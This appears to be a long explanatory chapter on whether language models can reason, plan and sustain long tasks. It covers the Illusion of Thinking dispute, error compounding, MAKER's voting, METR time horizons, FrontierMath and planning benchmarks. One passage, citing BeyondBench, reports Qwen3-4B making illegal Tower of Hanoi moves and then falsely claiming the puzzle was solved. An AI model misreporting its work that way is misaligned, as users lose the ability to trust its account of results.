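Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared pairs of similar models with and without long reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero, which the researchers called a collapse.

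Two other findings looked worse for the reasoning models. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less, though it had plenty of tokens left. Models also barely improved when they were given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and only had to carry it out.

The paper attracted quick replies. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the experiments had mistaken limits on typing for limits on reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi shows why this is a serious objection. To move *n* discs, a player has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then put the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Lawsen estimated that writing down a move takes about 10 tokens:

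| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could write out the puzzle's 13-disc solution in 64,000 tokens, even with a correct method, so a score of zero at 15 discs doesn't measure reasoning ability.

Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, states that *n* pairs can cross in a boat with *k* seats only if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. With three seats, the limit is five pairs. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and marked every model wrong on them.

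Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a reliable success rate. This shows that the models knew the method, but the test is much easier than it looks, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and writing it doesn't require keeping track of the discs.

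### What survived the corrections

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping towers of more than 12 discs and river crossings with six or more pairs, but the collapse remained. It began at seven or eight discs, where the full list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models failed before nine discs, but he argues that they stopped by choice, since some had written that they were cutting the list short "to avoid making this too long".

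That would explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. With ten, it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs, but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. A system that applied one rule consistently would handle the opening moves equally well in both cases.

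*BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model running without long reasoning, failed a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves to solve. At move 23 it put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It then listed another 40 moves, many of them impossible, and its output ended at move 63 with the false claim that the puzzle was solved.

Chance doesn't explain the failures either. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long list gives them more chances to slip. But when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy still collapsed. It did slightly worse, solving no eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it ran normally.

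The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Lawsen points out that a simple rule gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while some other puzzles require a search among many options. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had also seen few examples of larger river crossings, because these are rare on the web. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) similarly links how learnable a puzzle is to its structure, including the number of available moves and the length of the solution. These explanations may all be partly right, and the experiments can't separate them.

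Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The ban is a reasonable way to test whether a model can follow a procedure, though an employer would let the model use the program. I think reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures in text, even procedures they could describe correctly. The larger claim in the title, that their thinking was an illusion, doesn't follow from this. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and the paper doesn't compare the models with people.

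### Can a chain be too long?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limited Reasoning Space* that longer chains of thought, which allow more sequential work, help only up to a point. They tested seven models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1-mini, on competition problems from Omni-MATH. Accuracy rose and then fell as the models wrote more separate chains and took a majority vote of their answers. It also fell when the models searched too deeply through branching lines of reasoning.

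Their explanation is that small errors grow as each step builds on the last. They estimate the longest useful chain as

$$N_{\max}\approx\frac{\ln\left(1+R\,(e^{2\lambda}-1)\right)}{2\lambda}$$

Here $R$ is the total error at which the reasoning goes wrong, divided by the error that each step adds, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which existing errors grow. If $R$ is 1,000, a growth rate of 0.1 allows 27 steps, and a rate of 0.01 allows 153.

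The formula assumes that errors grow. If a model checks its work, so that old errors shrink from one step to the next, $\lambda$ is negative. At $\lambda = -0.1$, the accumulated error levels off at about 5.5 times the error from one step, far below the limit. Whether there is a maximum length therefore depends on how well the model corrects itself, which varies between models and can improve with training.

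An error in one chain can't spread to a separate one, so the voting result needs a different explanation. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

Li and colleagues also built a remedy, Halo, which detects signs that the model's attention is spreading too thinly, then has the model summarise its reasoning and restart from the summary. Halo scored 76.4% on RULER, three times the score of one competing method. Frontier models had already come close to the maximum on RULER by other means, so this is mainly evidence that weaker models benefit from summarising their reasoning and restarting.

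Shojaee and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem on easy puzzles, where models often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. But the newer models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath kept improving as they were given more tokens, up to 10 million per attempt. Extra reasoning can hurt, but nobody has found a fixed length beyond which it generally does.

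### Familiar problems in disguise

Another way to check for a general procedure is to change a problem's surface details but keep its logic the same. Song and colleagues describe many such tests, in which researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, shuffled the premises of an argument, replaced the names and numbers in arithmetic stories, added irrelevant details, or renamed the variables in computer programs. Scores often fell, even though someone who understood the original problem would hardly notice the difference. The ordering puzzles about Ann, Bob and Carl gave a similar result when their vocabulary changed.

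Other tests change a problem's logic but keep its wording nearly the same. The claims agent has probably seen thousands of policies that exclude flooding, so it may refuse the April claim out of habit. That would be wrong if this policy makes an exception for water that enters through storm damage, and the more familiar the rest of the wording is, the easier the exception is to miss. Song and colleagues report that small changes of this kind also expose weaknesses in how models handle mathematical stories.

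Real exams can provide a rough version of the same check. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but models did worse. One likely reason is that more of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

The survey also covers failures that appear without any disguise:

- **The reversal curse.** A model trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A.
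- **Composition.** A model may know two facts, or be able to solve two problems separately, and still fail when a question combines them.
- **Counting.** Even reasoning models sometimes miscount the letters in a word or the items in a list.

Song and colleagues call these failures fundamental, meaning that they come from the models' design. Their case is strongest for the reversal curse. The models that show it learn to predict text in only one direction, and BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, doesn't have the problem. The design could also plausibly explain counting errors, since models read tokens rather than letters. For composition, they blame "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking", which describes the failure without explaining it. A chain of thought also reduces the problem, so present designs can overcome at least part of it.

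The survey collects cases in which models went wrong, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Like any catalogue of failures, it doesn't show how often current models go wrong. Peiyang Song, one of its authors, told Live Science that scaling alone is unlikely to fix every failure. Nanni went much further in the same article and said that researchers have "basically found the limits of transformers".

Mohsin and colleagues give a reason Nanni might be right. They argue that training on the next token rewards text that sounds plausible rather than text that follows logically, so larger models will keep completing patterns when they should be drawing inferences. This is a fair criticism of pre-training, but it leaves out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a plausible argument that reaches the wrong answer gets no reward. The effect of that training is easiest to see in mathematics, where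 answers are simple to check.

### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems by professional mathematicians. Its four tiers range from advanced university exercises to research-level problems in Tier 4 that can take a specialist days or longer. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check.

When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, a month after the Apple paper, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI gives these scores for September 2026:

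| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem in the tier that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

The tests used at the two dates weren't identical. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the earlier failures may have been correct answers to faulty questions, but this can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, not 5%. The scores in the table are OpenAI's own and show each model's best result at any level of effort. They are unlikely to reflect favouritism, since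 two models from a competitor also scored above 70%.

These results refute the broad claim that reasoning models fail whenever a problem needs many dependent steps. They also make it unlikely that models can only repeat calculations they have seen, because recalling familiar solutions would not solve nearly all of a set of original research-level problems. A model may still build its solutions from familiar pieces, as mathematicians do, but it has to choose and combine them correctly.

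The scores don't affect the theorems about a single pass, because Astra, like other reasoning models, can write a chain of thought. They also don't show how many discs it could move without a program. A hard proof may depend on a few dozen good ideas, while the Tower of Hanoi requires thousands of routine moves without an error, so whether errors build up over work of that length is a separate question.

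FrontierMath also gives credit for the final answer, so a model can score a point even if its argument has a gap. Ability in mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to other work. In the same set of results, Astra scored 57.9% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Unlike a FrontierMath problem, the storm claim may have ambiguous wording, and no program can check whether the agent has read the exception correctly.

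## Do errors build up over long tasks?

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and Yann LeCun has argued that this dooms language models of the present kind. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the text so far. If each step is right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the answer, the chance of success over $n$ steps is

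$$P(\text{success})=p^{\,n}$$

A model that gets each step right with probability $p=0.99$ completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument holds only if the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and errors are never repaired. If an agent in the claims office gets 99% of its steps right and then fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37% to 90%.

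### Halving the errors doubles the length

The same formula also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
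| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single questions, yet it doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests and fast on long ones. But developers may not be able to keep halving the error rate.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models make errors at a constant rate. They wanted a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so they gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake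 within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' conversation histories to include a chosen share of wrong answers. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, so length alone caused part of the drop. Models with more than 200 billion weights largely avoided that problem, but their accuracy, too, fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because models learn to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible way to continue a text full of mistakes.

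Self-conditioning violates LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't change the result of his formula, which gives the chance of making no errors at all, because self-conditioning starts only after the first error. It does more harm in ordinary work, where an agent could recover from one mistake but not from the many that follow from it. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about which step in a run was wrong.

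Prompting models to reason before each answer didn't remove the effect, but training them to reason apparently did. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained to reason with reinforcement learning, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. That training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning, which may have helped by letting each turn start more or less afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that weren't reasoning, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Telling models to recheck their work worked less well because they used up their context windows and made new mistakes while checking.

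Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Adding a list of numbers is unusually easy because the additions can go in any order, but reasoning helped in the same way when the task was multiplying small tables of numbers, where order matters.

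These models date from 2025, and the task is far simpler than office work. Still, the results show that the error rate on a long task changes with training, written reasoning and what the harness leaves in the context window, so it isn't a fixed property of models that write one token at a time.

### A million moves without a mistake

The system around a model can also correct the model's errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning. Apple's researchers had earlier seen reasoning models collapse on the same puzzle at seven or eight discs.

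MAKER never asks a model for the whole solution. It repeats a short procedure for every move:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It returns one move and the new position.
2. The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because a confused model tends to produce both.
3. More copies answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
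4. The winning position goes to the next copy.

If every step has the same accuracy $p$ and the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance of completing $s$ steps without an error is

$$P(\text{success})=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

where $k$ is the lead an answer needs to win. Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, its chance of finishing a million moves is practically zero. With a required lead of two votes it is 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per move.

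The calculation assumes that copies of the model make mistakes independently, which was mostly true. When GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. But a few moves in the full run were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers helped mainly by removing some of the errors that the copies shared.

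In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, voting among several answers at each turn improved results only marginally. This is probably because every copy of the model received the same long history, which could cause all of them to err, while each copy in MAKER received only the current position.

That is also why MAKER needs a task that can be divided into self-contained steps. Each move depends only on the position of the discs and has one right answer, and software can immediately check whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so they tested whether models could carry out a plan, not find one. They describe promising early results with agents that split up large multiplications for themselves, but leave open which important problems can't be divided this way.

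The storm claim would be hard to divide because deciding which questions it raises is much of the work. If the model tends to overlook the exception for storm damage, three copies will probably all overlook it, and the vote will confirm the mistake. Splitting the work also fails when an agent needs to remember what it has tried. A programmer tracking down a fault learns from each failed repair, and a fresh copy that sees only the current program would not have those lessons.

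### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons measure longer work of this second kind, where tasks don't fall apart into independent pieces. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. **Time people.** Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
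2. **Run the agent.** It tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and passes or fails each time.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to the agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths.
4. **Read off the length.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

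where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new colleague two hours, and perhaps much less for somebody who knows the project.

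METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these values for January 2026:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

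In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours.

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference between old and new estimates. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

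Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' time horizons moved through most of this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

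Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

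### Running out of long tasks

METR's measurements became less useful as models came close to passing all of its tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. No task takes more than 30 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the point where its success-rate curve crosses 50% depends on just a few of them.

A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these problems, and METR suspects the model is simply good at that type of problem.

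On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. A value above 16 hours shows that the model is too strong for the test, but not whether progress has continued, sped up or slowed since.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This assessment includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The old ceiling therefore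 came from a shortage of long tasks. The new results make it risky to extend the coding trend to every other kind of work.

### Do agents have a half-life?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then fall like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, halving over every additional stretch of length $h$:

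$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. It is appealing because one number describes the agent completely. For example, the 80% horizon must be $\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5's results don't fit a constant half-life. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The agent was much less reliable on short tasks than a half-life of 289 minutes would imply.

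METR's method accounts for some of the gap. In March, METR corrected the fitting mistake that had lowered the 80% horizons of all models, but the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was still only about 0.1. Unexpected failures on very easy tasks also make a logistic curve much flatter. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. That raised the ratio to at least 0.22.

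Inaccurate task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that the time one person takes on a task often differs from the task's true length by a factor of two or three. Some tasks in the "30 minutes" group are therefore really much longer, and the agent's failures on them lower its 80% horizon. A rough correction for this brings the ratio for Opus 4.6 to about 0.17, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

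I think uneven difficulty explains much of what remains. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Overall, its 50% horizon is 118 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short but still completes most of the easy ones when they are long, so its success rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

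The risk of failure might also fall as an agent works. Kwa, West and colleagues credit much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and an agent that repairs its mistakes won't have a constant risk of failure. A more flexible formula allows for this:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

Ord's model is the case $k=1$. A value below 1 means the risk of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a value of about 0.48. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. METR's data record only whether an agent passed each task, so we can't tell from them whether the agent became less likely to fail as it worked or whether the longer tasks it passed were the easy ones. When METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, this flexible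 formula did about as well as the standard logistic curve.

The choice of curve affects which tasks an employer can give an agent. Suppose the employer needs 99% success from Claude Opus 4.5. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the agent could handle tasks of about 4 minutes. On a logistic curve through its two measured horizons, it could handle tasks of less than 7 seconds. Neither figure is very reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and even a few faulty ones would distort the result.

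### Reliability is more than average success

Two agents with the same average success rate can get very different results when they repeat tasks. In this example, the steady agent has a 50% chance of passing each task. The uneven agent always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest, which resembles GPT-5's performance on METR's tasks.

| | Average success | Passes all three tries | Passes at least one of three |
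|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Uneven agent | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The uneven agent is more consistent, and an employer who knew which tasks it could do would find it more useful. But it gains less from retries, and voting can't help on tasks that it always fails. A measure such as *Claw-Eval*'s Pass^3, which requires success on all three tries, therefore shows a difference in consistency that an average can hide. The best result from many attempts shows whether an agent can succeed at least once, which is useful mainly where a program can pick out the right answer.

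In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. They also found that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Both findings fit METR's results, in which the tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are a small fraction of the length of those they can complete 50% of the time. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for most office work. An agent that handled ten claims a day and got 99% of them right would still make about 12 mistakes in six months, which someone would have to find.

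Reliability may also be growing more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data OpenAI has released on its own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend had predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and a company's daily work differs from a fixed set of tasks. But Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, which fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier work.

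## Can AI systems plan and act in unfamiliar or messy settings?

Suppose a claims manager decides in May that the whole office should be using a new form by the end of June. Any current language model could write a sensible-looking plan in seconds to consult the staff, set up the form, train everyone and switch over. But the plan works only if each step is possible when it is due. If the computer department needs three weeks to set up the form, it won't be ready for a training day next Monday.

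Researchers in automated planning were working on this problem long before language models existed. They usually study a simplified version with exact rules, in which a program can check whether a plan would work.

### What makes a plan valid

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the list or deletes from it. If $s$ is the current state and the preconditions of action $a$ all hold, the next state is

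$$s'=(s\setminus \text{del}(a))\cup \text{add}(a)$$

Applying an action to a state means removing the facts that the action makes false, then adding the ones it makes true. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action's preconditions are true when it is taken and the goal holds in the final state.

Planning programs find such sequences by search. They try actions from the starting state, then from the states that result, using rules of thumb to pick out the promising ones. They need those rules because the number of states grows quickly. Five blocks can stand in stacks on a table in 501 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million.

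Block-stacking is one of the problems with which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues tested language models in *PlanBench* (2022). In one example, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have orange on top of red. A hand can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Here is a plausible plan that doesn't work:

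| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Lift yellow off orange | Yellow is on orange, nothing is on yellow, the hand is empty | Yes |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, nothing is on orange, the hand is empty | No, the hand is holding yellow |
| Put orange on red | The hand is holding orange, nothing is on red | Not reached |

A validator is a program that does this check. It keeps the list of true facts, tests each action's preconditions against it, updates the list after each action, and checks whether the goal has been met at the end. It would stop this plan at the second step and report that the hand isn't empty. Putting the yellow block on the table first makes the plan valid. GPT-4's six-step plan for this problem also moved the red block to the table, which was unnecessary but broke no rule, so the plan passed.

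### The claim that language models can't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who helped create PlanBench, became the best-known critic of language models as planners. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without an error and reached the goal.

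Evidence that models were recalling plans instead of working them out comes from disguised problems. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as block-stacking but uses different words for the actions and objects. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten models that don't reason at length before answering on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but all ten solved less than 5% of the disguised ones. When the prompt explained how to translate the disguised terms back into block-stacking, GPT-4 still solved only 10%.

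Kambhampati and colleagues suggested reasons why other researchers were more optimistic. A model asked for a wedding plan will list sensible things to do, but conflicts between the steps go unnoticed if nobody carries out the plan. Other studies used problems whose steps barely affected each other, or had people correct the plan through repeated prompts.

The critics also doubted that models could find their own mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Asking it to critique and revise its answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

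Their proposed remedy, the LLM-Modulo framework, lets a model suggest plans and leaves the checking to other software:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. External checkers, such as a validator, look for errors.
3. The harness returns the errors to the model, which proposes a new plan.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

Any plan this loop accepts is valid if the checkers have a correct description of the problem, but the model may never propose a plan that passes. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati cite earlier tests in which such a loop solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems and 70% of a set of package-delivery problems.

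Kambhampati and colleagues were right to recommend checking a model's plans with reliable software. They also claimed that language models, by design, cannot plan by themselves. They based this partly on the limited computation a model does per token. But a long chain of thought gets around that limit, and models trained to write one arrived within months.

### From five blocks to hundreds

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on their benchmark. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of those with random strings in place of the names. Earlier models had solved none of the problems with random strings.

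It did much worse on 110 larger problems, solving 23.6%. These had 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. It also had trouble recognising impossible goals. Of 100 problems with no solution, it correctly identified 27 and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. The tests cost about $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 ordinary problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) concluded that reasoning models were much better at proposing plans but still needed a checker.

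A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a far harder test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025). They generated 360 new problems in eight fields from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block-stacking with up to 477 blocks, elevator scheduling, deliveries and planetary rovers. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. For comparison, they ran LAMA, a strong conventional planner, for up to 30 minutes per problem. They then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names, which does not affect a conventional planner.

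Corrêa and colleagues updated the study in May 2026 with newer models and more planners:

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (2025) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 |
| Best conventional planner (2026) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |

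Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner, but that lead is too small to mean much when each problem was attempted only once. More important, it solved only 14 fewer problems with random names. In the 2024 tests, random names cut o1-preview's score from 97.8% to 37.3%, and models without long reasoning scored close to zero on disguised problems.

Results differed widely between fields. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while LAMA solved 15, but GPT-5 solved only 14 of the 45 rover problems, while LAMA solved 34. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer problems overall when names were replaced with random ones, but it solved a total of 32 fewer in some fields and 23 more in others. In block-stacking, it solved 28 problems with random names and 21 with ordinary ones. Chance may explain some of these changes, so the small overall drop doesn't prove that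 the model ignores names.

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps, every one of which had to be correct. But the puzzles are famous, and a strong model may recognise block-stacking from its rules alone and recall a method for it. Conventional planners also need far less computing hardware. LAMA used one processor core and 8 GB of memory, while running DeepSeek R1 takes an estimated 1,000 GB or more of memory on specialised chips.

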